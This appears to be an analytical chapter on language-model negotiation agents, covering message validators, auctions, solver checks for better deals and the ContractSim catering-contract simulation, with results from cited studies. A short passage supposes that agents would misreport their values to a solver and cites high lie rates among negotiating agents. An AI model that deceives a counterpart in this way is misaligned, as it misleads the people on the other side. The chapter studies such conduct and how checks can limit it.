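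The validator next checks the form of the message. In Albayaydh and Zhao's format, an offer must include the task, the turn number, the sender's share of each good and the deadline. An acceptance must name the offer it accepts, so the two sides can't accept different terms. In *LLM-X* (2026), an exchange for people's personal agents, a gateway can similarly check messages against published templates. A well-formed message can still be an impossible move. Zhang and colleagues count it as a violation when an agent accepts before the other side has offered anything, or makes an offer without a price.

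Albayaydh and Zhao's framework checks turn order with one condition, "offer.turn == previous message.turn + 1", which catches messages that arrive twice or out of order. Taken literally, it lets through two correctly numbered offers in a row from the same agent. Catching those would require a condition on who sent the last message. Another condition fixes the deadline when the task begins, so neither agent can move it later to pressure the other.

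The next rule concerns quantities. The framework requires that the shares in an offer "sum to <= 1.0 per issue across both agents' most recent proposals", where each proposal gives the share that its sender wants. Suppose one agent asks for 80% of good B and the other replies by asking for 60%. The demands total 140%, so the rule would block the reply, even though conflicting demands are the reason to negotiate. The second agent could ask for at most the remaining 20%, which amounts to accepting the first offer. The working code may be more lenient, since the paper leaves out that part of the program. A sounder rule would require each proposal, taken on its own, to allocate exactly the amount available of each good. If the rule required only that a proposal allocate no more than that amount, a deal that left 20 units of A to nobody would pass.

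For the filters, the same step compares the total cost with the budget of 1,200. A price of 4.10 fails because 300 filters would cost 1,230. If the agent buys from several suppliers, the validator also has to keep a running total. Otherwise three purchases of 500 could each pass, even though they add up to 1,500.

The last check compares the deal with the reservation value. At 3.95 the filters cost 1,185, which fits the budget but is 15 more than the other supplier would charge. A firm that gives its validator only a budget will miss this. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which tests agents in consumer markets, reports that some buyers went over budget and some sellers agreed to prices below cost. Even o4-mini, which made no such mistakes at other budget levels, occasionally sold at a loss to a buyer with very little money. A validator with the right limits would have stopped all of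 these deals. But buyers with large budgets also often overpaid, in some cases after disclosing the budget, and a budget check doesn't stop that.

Albayaydh and Zhao name individual rationality as a goal, but their published conditions for bargaining don't test it. A program between two firms is also a bad place for that test, because its errors could reveal the firms' limits. If it returned an error whenever the supplier asked for more than the buyer's limit of 3.90, the supplier could find that limit by lowering its price until the errors stopped. It is safer for each principal to test only its own agent's messages, and this is enough because a bad deal can't happen unless the agent offers or accepts it.

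If a message breaks a hard rule, for example by referring to a deadline that has passed, Albayaydh and Zhao's program returns it to the sender with an error. If a message is only suspicious, the program delivers the message with a note attached and logs the event. A validator could instead block messages without explanation, but an agent that isn't told what was wrong may repeat the mistake until time runs out.

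### When is a worse offer a mistake?

Among other patterns, Albayaydh and Zhao flag an offer that is worse for its sender than the sender's previous offer, which they say may indicate confusion or an unintended concession. Under their format, an agent may not do this two turns in a row without giving a reason code.

But people normally bargain by making offers that are progressively worse for themselves. If a seller comes down from 100 to 92 and then to 85.6, both reductions would raise the flag. TERMS-Bench has the opposite rule. Zhang and colleagues record a violation when an agent takes back a concession, which happens when a buyer lowers an offer or a seller raises one. An agent bargaining over price can therefore satisfy both rules only by never changing its offer.

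So most flags just mark concessions. A reason code doesn't help much, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for any concession. False alarms do little harm in an experiment, since the program still delivers the message, but people in a firm who see a flag on every ordinary concession will soon stop reading the flags. A flag could even do harm if it reaches the counterpart along with the offer. When several terms change at once, the counterpart can't easily tell whether the new package is worse for the sender, and the flag would reveal that it is.

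Other tests separate errors from concessions better, and a principal can run them without knowing the other side's values:

- Is the offer worse for the sender than one that the counterpart has already put on the table? If the supplier asks for 3.70 and the buyer's agent replies with 3.80, the agent should simply have accepted.
- Does the offer breach the sender's reservation value?
- Does the sender give something up without the counterpart receiving it, for example by dropping its claim to 20 units that then go to nobody?

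These tests would catch only blatant mistakes. The agents in the car experiment, which gave away terms without asking for anything in return, would usually pass all of them because the other side benefited from each concession.

### What the validator changed

Albayaydh and Zhao tested their framework on the two-good problem with two Llama models, both hosted on Groq. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The agents talked freely, used the structured format without a validator, or used it with one. Each model played 30 trials per condition. In the standard version of the task, an even split has an efficiency ratio of 0.75.

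| Model | Condition | Agreements | Average efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% (about 97% corrected) | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured and validated | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
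| Llama 4 Scout | Structured and validated | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

There is no good evidence that the validator made deals better on average. Llama 3.1's efficiency rose by 0.024 (standard error about 0.03) and Scout's fell by 0.007 (standard error about 0.02). With so few trials, both changes are compatible with no effect.

Albayaydh and Zhao regard the narrower spread as their most robust result because it appears in both models. Llama 3.1's drop from 0.152 to 0.083 is probably real, but Scout's drop from 0.066 to 0.058 could easily be due to chance. Llama 3.1's deals also varied less in free conversation than in the structured format without a validator, so the validator may partly have fixed a problem that the format introduced.

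The format itself seems to have helped Scout more. Scout's average rose from 0.761 to 0.835 when it had to state its terms in a structured offer, while Llama 3.1's average barely changed.

A narrow spread is useful to a firm that wants predictable results, but it isn't a sign of good deals. If every pair of agents split both goods evenly, the spread in the standard task would be zero and every deal would waste a quarter of the value.

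The experiment also reveals little about how the validator had its effect. Albayaydh and Zhao planned to count the validator's interventions and how many changed the outcome, but reported neither count. They also didn't measure the delay or extra cost. Both models are much weaker than the current flagships, and they never negotiated with each other, as different models would when two firms meet.

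Agents almost always failed at a harder task, in which three of them had to divide five jobs, each knowing only its own costs. They agreed in 1 of 24 trials, and that agreement reached only 52.2% efficiency. To agree, all three had to settle on the same one of 243 possible assignments within six rounds. Because of a gap in the code, the agents received the strict format even in trials that were supposed to be free conversation. Albayaydh and Zhao then used up their daily quota of model calls before they could run the validated trials, so the failure isn't evidence against validators, although it may be a warning about strict formats. They suspect that the format was part of the difficulty, but they hadn't logged the conversations and couldn't confirm it.

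### An auction that makes honesty pay

A principal with several possible buyers can avoid haggling by holding an auction, and some auctions remove the reason to bluff. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, every bidder submits one secret bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Albayaydh and Zhao used three bidders, who valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. If all three bid their true values, the third bidder wins, pays 65 and gains 25.

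Bidding one's true value is the best strategy here because a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not what it then pays. Let v be a bidder's value and m the highest bid among its rivals.

- If m is below v, any bid above m wins and gains v − m, while any bid below m gains nothing. Bidding v wins.
- If m is above v, winning would cost more than the item is worth. Bidding v avoids winning.

The bidder that values the item at 90 could bid 70 and still pay 65, but if it bid 60, it would lose the item and its gain of 25. If the bidder that values the item at 65 bid 95 to win, it would pay 90, which is 25 more than the item is worth to it.

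Economists call such rules strategy-proof, because honesty is best whatever the others do. The incentive compatibility in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem is weaker, since it only requires honesty to be best if the other party is honest too. Their theorem doesn't apply here because the seller has no hidden cost and the item is for sale in any case. The general form of the rule, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, charges a winner for the loss it causes the others. Without the 90 bidder, the 65 bidder would have won the item, so that loss is 65.

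A validator can enforce many of an auction's rules. Under Albayaydh and Zhao's conditions, no bid may reach another bidder before the auction closes, and the auctioneer must compute the price using the auction's pricing rule. Each bidder also sends a code computed from its bid and a secret random number. When the bidder later reveals both, the validator can recompute the code and check whether the bid has changed.

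However, the auctioneer sees the bids before the auction closes. An auctioneer working for the seller could add a fake bid of 89, so the bidder who offered 90 would pay 89 instead of 65. Every listed condition would still hold, because 89 would be the second-highest bid.

The validator can't make the bidders honest either. Each model played 30 auctions, and the bidder who valued the item at 90 won every time. With Scout, that bidder bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. With Llama 3.1, it did so only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a model won't necessarily bid honestly even when the rule makes honesty optimal, and that a firm may change how its agents bid simply by changing the model.

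That conclusion seems right, but the perfect allocation record is partly due to the wide gaps between the values. With the nearest rival valuing the item at 65, a bid of 75 wins at the same price as a bid of 90. Against a rival bidding its true value of 85, the bid of 75 would have lost the item, and against one bidding its true value of 95, a bid of 100 would have won it at a loss of 5. Scout's record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 30 identical bids on one set of values are closer to one observation than to 30.

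Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran a broader test with three bidders and random values from 0 to 49. All four of their models bid too little on average, from 0.5 too low for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 5.3 for Gemma 3, and some bids missed the true value by 10 to 20. The most common written plan was to bid just below the item's value and keep the difference as profit. That makes sense if the winner pays its own bid, but not under the second-price rule. GPT-4o planned to bid low about equally often whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

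A bid of 30 from a bidder with a value of 34 is a valid message, so a program that checks messages between the parties would not reject it. A validator on the bidder's side could compare the two numbers. But if it has access to the value, it could submit 34 itself, and the bidder would not need a language model to choose the bid.

Changing the auction format can prevent such errors. In an ascending auction, the price rises in small steps and each bidder says only whether it is still in. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which its last rival dropped out. The allocation and payment rules are the same as in the sealed-bid version, but it is easier to see that a bidder should stay in while the price is below the item's value. Zhu, Shah and Parkes found that the ascending format cut Gemma 3's average shortfall from 5.3 to 0.3 and GPT-4o's from 3.3 to 0.5, although Gemini 2.0 Flash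 improved only from 1.6 to 1.2. A short explanation that the bid decides whether you win and not what you pay also reduced the average size of the errors in sealed bids, from 3.20 to 1.95. More capable models already bid close to their true values, so these changes matter mainly for firms that run cheaper models.

### Valid terms, weak deals

Kong, Yang and Hou (2026), in *TradeWar*, built a validator into a simulation in which six countries bargain over tariffs and shares of each other's markets. When two countries reach an agreement, a program translates it into terms that state the parties, the product, the direction of trade, the type and size of the change, and its duration. The program then checks four things:

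- The term involves only the two countries that negotiated it, in consistent roles as importer and exporter.
- The countries have an existing trade link for the product.
- The simulation supports that type of term.
- The shares that an importer grants to its suppliers add up to no more than 100%.

The program discards any term that fails. If the only fault is an obvious mix-up of importer and exporter, it may instead repair the term and record the change.

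Kong and colleagues' own agent, TACTIC, runs a similar check before it signs. They state that this checker "does not decide whether a strategically weak but feasible agreement should be accepted". It is sensible to keep that decision out of the checker, because whether a country already trades machinery with its partner has a definite answer, while whether it should have asked for more depends on what else it could have got.

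The simulation scores each country's economic health from 0 to 100, based on growth, unemployment, inflation, trade balance and progress towards trade targets. An agent that reasoned step by step but had no memory of earlier talks reached agreement 75% of the time and scored 57.1. TACTIC, which also learns from how its earlier deals turned out, reached agreement 85% of the time and scored 68.8. Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of deals.

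Their table only partly supports that conclusion. The five agents rank in the same order on agreement and on the index, from a random program (15% and 38.4) up to TACTIC, but the gaps between them differ in size across the two measures. The step-by-step agent gains 60 percentage points of agreement and about 19 index points over the random program, while TACTIC adds only 10 more percentage points of agreement but nearly 12 more index points. All the language-model agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the same team designed both TACTIC and the test.

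Two logged negotiations show how little an agreement may achieve. In both, a machinery exporter was 24% short of its sales target. In one, the two sides agreed in friendly terms on broad market access, and the shortfall fell only to 21%. In the other, they agreed on a specific market share and a tariff cut, and it fell to 10%.

Contracts that are each valid can also be impossible to fulfil together. Suppose an exporter can produce 100 units and signs contracts with two importers for 80 each. Both contracts pass because the validator adds up each importer's shares but not the exporter's commitments. If the importers have equal priority, the simulation delivers 50 units to each. A running total of promised output would catch this, just as a running total of spending catches an agent that exceeds its budget over several purchases.

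Having no rule violations is also weak evidence of a good result. In TERMS-Bench, the models that captured the largest and smallest shares of the surplus both had no critical violations. This matters most where any valid offer is accepted. On its lowest setting, *LLM-X* accepts the first valid offer that arrives, so the agent may never see a better one.

The even split of the two goods passes every check described here. The offer contains all the required fields, arrives in turn and before the deadline, and has shares of each good that add up to exactly 1. Each agent gets 150, which is better than no deal, but together they miss out on a quarter of the 400 available. The validator might flag the split as a worse offer if its sender had opened by asking for more, but it could flag the deal worth 400 for the same reason.

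A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem. A minimum of 175 for each agent would block the even split and let through the deal that gives each agent 200. But we would have to know that 200 each was possible before we could know that 175 was a sensible minimum. If both goods were worth half as much to the first agent, it would get only 150 even if it received everything, and the same minimum would block every deal.

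## Can a solver tell whether a better deal was available?

To find out that 200 each was possible, someone has to search the deals that the agents didn't propose. A solver check does this by computation. It takes the proposal x, the set F of feasible deals and each party's utility function, and looks for a deal y in F and the largest number t such that

uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) + t for every party i.

In words, it makes the smallest gain of any party as large as possible. If x is feasible, t is never negative, because y can be x itself. If t is positive, every party would be better off with y than with x, so x is not Pareto-efficient. The parties don't have to trust the search, because each can work out what y is worth to it.

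The even split of the two goods gives each agent 150, so the solver has to make t as large as possible subject to

- 2a + b ≥ 150 + t
- 300 − a − 2b ≥ 150 + t
- a and b both between 0 and 100.

The answer is a = 100, b = 0 and t = 50. The first agent takes all of A, the second takes all of B, and each gets 200. No deal does better on this measure, because the two utilities never add up to more than 400 and the even split already provides 300. That leaves 100 to share, so the agents can't both gain more than 50. This problem is a linear program, since every condition limits a weighted sum of the unknowns. Ordinary software solves linear programs quickly, even with thousands of unknowns.

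The units of utility affect which improvement the solver picks, but not whether it finds one. If we doubled all the second agent's utility numbers, the solver would give the first agent all of A and 10 units of B. In the original units, the first agent would gain 60 and the second 30. Here too, the gains can be called equal only if both agents' utilities are measured in a common unit.

### When the solver finds nothing

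If t = 0, no feasible deal makes every party strictly better off. This condition is slightly weaker than Pareto efficiency. Suppose the first agent has no use for good B but holds all of A and half of B. It can't gain anything, so t is 0, yet giving its 50 units of B to the second agent would leave it no worse off and be worth 100 to the second. To catch such cases, the solver can also maximise the sum of the gains while leaving nobody worse off than under x. If the maximum is also zero, x is Pareto-efficient.

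Even then, the deal may be unfair or smaller than it could be. Giving the first agent everything passes the solver check, and so does giving it all of A and half of B. The check also leaves out outside offers unless someone adds them as conditions, so it doesn't replace comparing the deal with each party's reservation value.

A result of zero also depends on which deals the solver can consider. If F includes cash payments, giving everything to the first agent no longer passes, since the second agent could then buy B. The solver can't find a deal with a payment, a later delivery date or a smaller order unless F includes such deals. Errors in the recorded preferences also carry over into its answer.

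The same computation works for failed talks if each party's no-deal value dᵢ replaces uᵢ(x), and a solver may be most useful there. Cosentino and colleagues report that, in the car experiment, telling both agents the other side's priorities cut the average distance between their agreements and the nearest efficient contract from 0.084 to 0.053. But the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 5% to 13%. A solver used only to improve the agreements would have missed these failed negotiations, where more value was lost.

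### Improving a deal after both sides have signed

Raiffa (1985), in *Post-settlement settlements*, named the idea of searching for a better deal after an agreement. A third party learns what each side values and proposes a change to the signed deal. If either side refuses, the original deal stands. Weiss, in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, describes a simpler version in which the parties pause before carrying out the deal and ask each other whether they can improve it.

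In *Bargaining and Compromise*, Luban (1985) associates Raiffa with a school of thought in which negotiators keep making Pareto improvements until none remain. The book chapter *Postsettlement settlements* warmly recommends his proposal, but its author had met no business person who knew of it. People may be reluctant to reopen a deal that took weeks to reach. Software agents could add the extra step in seconds, and the right to refuse means neither principal can end up with less than the signed deal was worth to it.

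That guarantee takes the signed deal as given, but parties that expect a solver to improve the deal may negotiate differently. Suppose the first agent insists on 60 units of each good and gets them. The utilities are then 180 and 120, so the first agent has done worse than the 200 it would get from swapping A for B. If a solver then raises both utilities by the same amount, they become 220 and 160, and the first agent ends up better off than if it had made the swap. Because the solver removes the waste but preserves the first agent's advantage, agents have less reason to look for good trades themselves and more reason to fight over the division.

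The agents also have a reason to misreport their values. Starting from the even split, suppose the first agent reports valuing A at 0.6 a unit when its true value is 2. By that report, it gains little from extra units of A, so the solver compensates by giving it about 23 units of B as well as all of A. The first agent's true utility is then about 223, and the second agent's is about 153. If the second agent also claims to value B at 0.6, the solver recommends the opposite swap, with all of B going to the first agent and all of A to the second. That swap is worth only 100 to each, less than the even split, so both refuse it. Each ends up with 50 less than if both had been honest.

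Nobody has tested how often language-model agents would do this. The high lie rates in PieArena suggest that at least some would try if their instructions rewarded only their own side's result.

### A solver as the measure of an experiment

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used linear programming in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* to measure how much of the available surplus different negotiators found. They recruited 216 people online and put them in groups of three. Each player started with 10 chips of each of two, three or four colours. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. If one player values blue chips at $0.20 and another at $0.90, each blue chip that moves from the first to the second creates $0.70 of surplus.

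Players took turns offering some chips of one colour for some of another, and could not converse freely. The other two accepted or refused, and if both accepted, chance decided which of them got the trade. The game ended after nine proposals, and people could earn the increase in the value of their chips as a bonus. Qian and colleagues then repeated the 144 games with groups made up entirely of copies of GPT-4o, of Gemini 1.5 Pro or of a Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agent is a program that lists the chip values the other players might have, removes those inconsistent with each acceptance or refusal, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

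The benchmark is the division of chips with the greatest total value under which nobody ends up worse off than at the start. It assumes full information, so Qian and colleagues don't expect players to reach it. These are the results with three colours:

| Group | Share of the greatest possible surplus | Proposer's average gain from an accepted trade | Chips offered per chip requested, in accepted trades |
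|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agent | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

This is the experiment mentioned earlier in which people and language models reached similar totals in different ways. People's and GPT-4o's totals did not differ statistically significantly with any number of colours. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, which looks fair, while GPT-4o gave away many more chips than it asked for. Some of its proposals lost it money, although it had been instructed to propose only trades with a positive value.

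Generosity doesn't lower a group's total when all its members are equally generous, because what one copy gives away another receives. The same agent could lose heavily to a counterpart that takes more than it gives. The solver's total can't be used to detect this, and Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups. GPT-4o also often traded chips early and then didn't have them when a better offer came. In one game, a player made $1.80 by giving up nine of its ten red chips, then couldn't accept an offer worth $2.00 on the next turn because it had only one red chip left.

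The Bayesian agent's 80% probably overstates its ability. Its makers gave it the true odds of every value, and it assumed that others would accept any trade that gained them something, which was correct because they were copies of the same program. Qian and colleagues doubt that its behaviour would carry over to real negotiations, especially repeated ones that depend on trust. The two language models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models would score, but the point about totals doesn't depend on the model.

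### Letting a program choose the offer

If language models talk well but choose poor numbers, a developer can let a program choose the numbers. He et al. (2018), cited by Cosentino et al., had already separated strategy from wording. *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia et al., 2024) describes an early version of this approach for large language models. Xia et al. collected price histories for 930 Amazon products and had language models play the buyer against GPT-3.5. The buyers tended to open close to their budget, which left little room for a gain. GPT-4's first bid averaged 90% of its budget.

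Xia and colleagues replaced the model's choice of price with a formula. In turn t of at most t_m turns, the buyer offers

p = (0.5 + 0.5 × t / t_m) × B,

where B is its budget. With a budget of 100 and ten turns, the offers start at 50 and rise by 5 each turn. The buyer accepts as soon as the seller asks for p or less, and the language model only puts the offer into words. The headline result is that the buyers' deal rate rose from 26.67% to 88.88%. Even Phi-2, a small model built for simple programming that could rarely complete a negotiation before, completed 890 of the 930.

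Many of those deals were bad for the seller. Yi-34B, one of the models that used the formula, took 225% of the available surplus as a buyer, which is possible only if the seller often sold below cost. Where no price could suit both sides, Yi-34B's deal rate rose from 13% to 75%, and the seller lost money on those sales. The experiment shows how much the numbers matter, but the high deal rate is partly due to GPT-3.5's mistakes. Catching them required a check on the seller's profit. A solver check wouldn't have caught them, because every price is Pareto-efficient when price is the only term.

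The formula is a fixed schedule and doesn't search for anything. Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, built an agent that uses a solver to choose its offers when two sides divide several kinds of camping supplies. The agent asks what the other side wants and judges whether the other side's offers are becoming more generous or greedier. It then has a linear-programming solver maximise

S_own + (1 − λ) × S_partner, with S_own no higher than a set ceiling,

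where each S is a side's score. When λ is near 1, the solver cares almost only about the agent's own score, and when λ is near 0, it weighs both equally. GPT-4o, the model behind the agent, set λ at about 0.9 against greedy partners and about 0.3 against generous ones. The solver runs many times with slightly different settings to produce a list of candidates. The agent picks one after estimating how likely the partner is to accept it and how well it fits a negotiation tactic.

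In the agreements it reached, this agent averaged 24.31 points, compared with 20.75 for a version without the optimiser. But it walked away from 16% of its negotiations instead of 4%. Over all 100 runs, its own average was only slightly higher (21.22 versus 20.12), while its partner's fell from 16.36 to 12.98, so the combined average fell from about 36.5 to 34.2. Against a partner told to be greedy, 85% of the talks failed. Six experts rated the agent's offers as more strategic than its partner's, at 2.91 versus 1.98 on a four-point scale. A solver optimises whatever objective it is given, and this one mostly benefited one side and could not guarantee that the other would agree.

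Newer work more often trains the model to choose good numbers itself. A fixed formula can't learn from the opponent, and a model that only writes the words can't improve the formula. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a model on 802 of Xia and colleagues' products and tests it on the other 128. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters learned to sell to several possible buyers. Training raised its deal rate from 35.5% to 82.8% and its share of the surplus from about 5% to 70%, and cut sales below cost from 14.8% to 0.0%. The model was tested on tasks like those it trained on, so these results may not hold for a firm with different products or tougher buyers.

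In a middle approach, Bergemann and colleagues let the model choose the offer but instructed it to calculate the offer's utility in code first. This guards against arithmetic errors, but the model may still choose a poor offer after calculating its value correctly.

Choosing an offer separately from its wording should make an agent only slightly less persuasive. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, most of the result evidently came from the offers, and messages helped only a little. Agents realised 95.4% of the possible surplus with messages and 92.8% when they could exchange only numbers. The agreement rate was 98.9% with messages and 96.4% without them.

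A developer who separates choosing the offer from writing the message has to make sure that the two match. Zhang and colleagues told the model that wrote messages for their simulated counterpart to repeat the exact price, keep the chosen action and add no new information. Putting the binding terms in a structured block would enforce the match.

### Getting both sides' values into the solver

A full solver check needs the utilities of every party, and a buyer won't willingly tell a seller its limit. Both could instead give their figures to a mediator that runs the solver and shows them only the proposed change. They would have to trust the mediator to keep the figures secret and to run the agreed computation. A mediating platform that earns a commission on the price, for example, would have a reason to favour expensive deals.

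Private computation reduces the need for trust. The parties split their figures among several computers so that no single computer can read them. Suppose the first agent values A at 2, the second values it at 1, and three computers have to add these values. The first agent splits 2 into 41, −17 and −22, and the second splits 1 into −8, 30 and −21. Each computer receives one piece from each agent and adds them. The results are 33, 13 and −43, which add up to the correct total of 3, but no computer has seen either agent's value. Real systems use much larger random numbers. A solver also has to multiply and compare, which requires extra messages between the computers, so the calculation runs more slowly than on open data.

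Neither method stops the parties from lying. The first agent can report 0.6 to a mediator or an encrypted program as easily as to its counterpart. The proposed change also reveals information about preferences. If the solver recommends swapping all of A for all of B, each side learns which good the other cares about more. An agent that could run the solver repeatedly with different proposals could probably work out the other side's weights quite closely, so it's safer to allow only one run per deal.

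A principal can also look for better deals using only its own values, by offering several packages that are worth the same to it and letting the other side pick. Harvard's Program on Negotiation recommends making multiple offers like this to create value with a reluctant counterpart. Starting from the even split, the first agent could offer to take either 85 units of A and no B, or 60 units of A and 50 of B. Both are worth 170 to it, 20 more than the even split. The second agent would choose the first package, which leaves it with 215 instead of 140. Both sides gain without a mediator, though the second agent's choice still reveals something about what it wants.

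### Too many good deals and too many possible ones

The solver's proposal is only one of many improvements on the even split. The efficient deals that hurt neither side range from one worth 150 to the first agent and 225 to the second, to one worth 225 to the first and 150 to the second. Maximising the smallest gain selects 200 each, which looks neutral here, but a mediator who wanted to help the first agent could choose the deal that gives it 225 and truthfully say that nobody had lost. The parties should therefore agree on the rule for choosing a deal before they see what it would give them.

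The difficulty of the search depends on whether the terms interact. The car negotiation had ten terms. Six of them, such as model, colour and warranty, are choices from a list, which makes 810 combinations. For each one, a small linear program can set the price and the other three numerical terms, so an ordinary computer could check every combination quickly. Qian and colleagues' benchmark is also easy to compute for small groups, although doubling the number of players multiplies their upper limit on the computing work by about 11.

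A contract is harder to check when the value of one clause depends on which others are included, because the solver may have to consider whole packages instead of one clause at a time. Thirty yes-or-no clauses make over a billion packages, and sixty make over a billion billion. Good software can rule out large groups of packages at once, but not always enough to make the search practical. Uncertain outcomes add more work because the solver must also estimate each package's value across many possible futures.

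If a solver stops before its search is complete, finding one better deal is still enough to show that the original was poor, but finding none doesn't show that it was efficient. Many solvers also report an upper limit on what the unexplored packages could offer. Suppose the contract is worth $100,000. If the limit means that no deal could give every party more than $50 extra, the firm can reasonably stop looking. If the limit is $20,000, the solver's failure to find a better deal is very weak evidence that none exists.

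## Can a written contract be tested before it is carried out?

A solver can compare two deals only if it knows what each is worth. Valuing a division of goods takes a little arithmetic, but many proposals are promises about what the parties will do over weeks or months, and their value depends on how the parties act. Suppose a caterer promises a customer two bowls of soup a week for five weeks. Each bowl takes one tomato, and between half and all of the tomatoes the caterer orders arrive. If it orders two each week, it receives one or two with equal odds, so its chance of keeping the promise in all five weeks is 1 in 32. If it orders four, it always has enough, but it still loses money if the customer doesn't pay.

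Sajja and colleagues built a simulation called ContractSim to put numbers on promises like this. The catering contract mentioned earlier is its main setting.

### From a text to a number

The customer has $200 and wants pizza, pasta and soup, with at least one of each in every delivery week. The customer pays in six of the contract's eleven weeks, and the caterer delivers in the five in between. Only the caterer knows the odds of price rises, spoilage and lost deliveries, and only the customer knows what the dishes are worth to it. The task has six versions, which differ in how uncertain the supplies are, how much the customer values the dishes and how much cash the caterer starts with.

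Uncertain supplies quickly use up the gains from trade. When the customer's values are low, one of each dish is worth $21 to it. The ingredients cost $8 when supplies are steady, but about $16 on average in the most uncertain version, because part of each order goes missing. An order big enough to guarantee the week's dishes costs about $24 there. Leftovers can be used the next week, but up to two units of each ingredient may spoil first.

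ContractSim evaluates a contract in three steps. First, a separate language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, translates the text into a form that lists the price of each dish, the quantities due in each delivery week, the six payments and any of four supported clauses about what happens when something goes wrong. The completed form defines C, the condition introduced earlier that the course of events has to meet.

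The second step is to compute the satisfaction probability, the chance that C will hold. A program finds a good way for the caterer to keep its promises by starting at the last delivery week and working backwards. For every combination of stock, cash and current prices, it considers each order the caterer could afford and calculates

P(this week) = Σ Pr(outcome) × s(outcome) × P(next week),

where s is 1 if the caterer can make this week's delivery and 0 if it can't, and P(next week) is the chance of completing the rest of the contract from the situation that the outcome leads to. With two weeks of soup left, ordering two tomatoes each time gives ½ × ½ = ¼, and ordering four gives 1. Among the orders with at least a 95% chance of completing the contract, the program picks the most profitable. If no order reaches 95%, it picks the most reliable.

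The third step is to estimate what the contract is worth to each side over the same possible futures:

- customer's utility = budget + value of the dishes delivered − payments
- caterer's utility = payments − cost of ingredients

Both estimates assume conditional compliance, as described earlier. They don't assume an equilibrium because games like this one have many, including some in which nobody trades. The contract is mutually beneficial if neither side expects to end up worse off than it would with no deal.

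These steps can expose faults that a rule validator would miss. A contract may state every quantity, add up correctly and fit the budget, yet have only a 55% chance of success.

### What the models agreed to

Three recent models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, negotiated the catering contract in every pairing, including with themselves. Each pairing negotiated each of the six versions three times, for a total of 162 negotiations of up to 50 rounds each. All but three ended in agreement.

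The contracts were worse than that agreement rate suggests. Their average chance of success was 90.0%, and 77.4% of them met the 95% threshold. Both sides could expect to gain from 84.9% of the 159 contracts, but in the other 24 at least one side could expect to end up worse off than with no deal.

Uncertain supplies caused most of the problems. When supplies were steady, some contracts were as good as any that a program with full knowledge of both sides could find. In four of the six versions, all nine pairings produced contracts that were mutually beneficial on average. Only three pairings did so in the version with the most uncertain supplies and low values, and seven did when supplies were equally uncertain but values were higher and there was more starting cash. Each average covers only three contracts, so the ranking of individual pairings means little, but the drop from nine to three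 is hard to explain by chance.

The models also sometimes signed a contract that was worth less to them than a feasible offer the other side had made earlier, which ContractSim records as acceptance regret. Suppose the customer proposes terms that would earn the caterer $40 on average, but the caterer holds out for more and eventually signs a contract worth $30. Depending on the model, acceptance regret occurred in 0.0% to 27.8% of agreements for customers and 13.7% to 31.5% for caterers.

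Turning down $40 in the hope of getting $50 can be a reasonable risk, even though it sometimes fails. Signing at $30 without first asking whether the $40 offer still stands is harder to justify. The measure also counts a loss of one cent the same as a loss of $10. It values every offer using supply odds that the customer didn't know, so hidden information may explain part of the customers' regret.

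Telling the agents not to accept anything worse than an earlier proposal made no significant difference. A program could work better than this instruction by recording the counterpart's offers, estimating what each is worth and showing the agent the best one before it signs.

### Planning for things to go wrong

A contract written in ordinary language can say what happens if a delivery falls short, which a bare list of prices and quantities can't. ContractSim supports three optional clauses of this kind:

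- Substitution lets the caterer replace one pizza with two pastas or four soups, once it has delivered a minimum of each dish.
- Rollover adds a small shortfall to the next delivery.
- Payment deduction lets the customer subtract the price of the missing dishes from the next payment. If a $10 pizza is missing and the next payment is $68, the customer pays $58.

The contract may also let one side stop performing if the other breaks it. Sajja and colleagues show through calculations that optional clauses can make contracts more valuable without making them less reliable. The models added such clauses only when told to consider them, and the contracts then became hardly any more reliable.

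One reason may be that adding a clause changes the value of the contract's other terms. For their later tests, Sajja and colleagues wrote contracts that benefited both sides, then added clauses without changing the prices or quantities. The payment deduction clause alone made 9 of 30 contracts stop benefiting both sides. An agent that adds a protective clause at the end of the talks therefore has to recalculate the value of the whole contract, and perhaps change the price.

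A simple concession rule did better than the models. It is the locally rational negotiator described earlier, with a target that falls along a curve instead of a straight line:

target at time t = no-deal value + (opening target − no-deal value) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/5)),

where T is the deadline. Most of the concession comes early. After a tenth of the time, the target has already fallen 63% of the way. To make an offer, an agent tries 10,000 random changes to the last one and proposes one of those that land just above its target. The rule's estimates are crude. The customer assumes that every dish will arrive, and the caterer uses average prices and ignores spoilage.

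Even so, two programs following this rule found mutually beneficial contracts in the version with the most uncertain supplies, where most pairs of models didn't. The programs' advantage over the models grew as supplies became less certain. Neither program knew the other side's private information, so hidden information can't fully explain why the models did worse.

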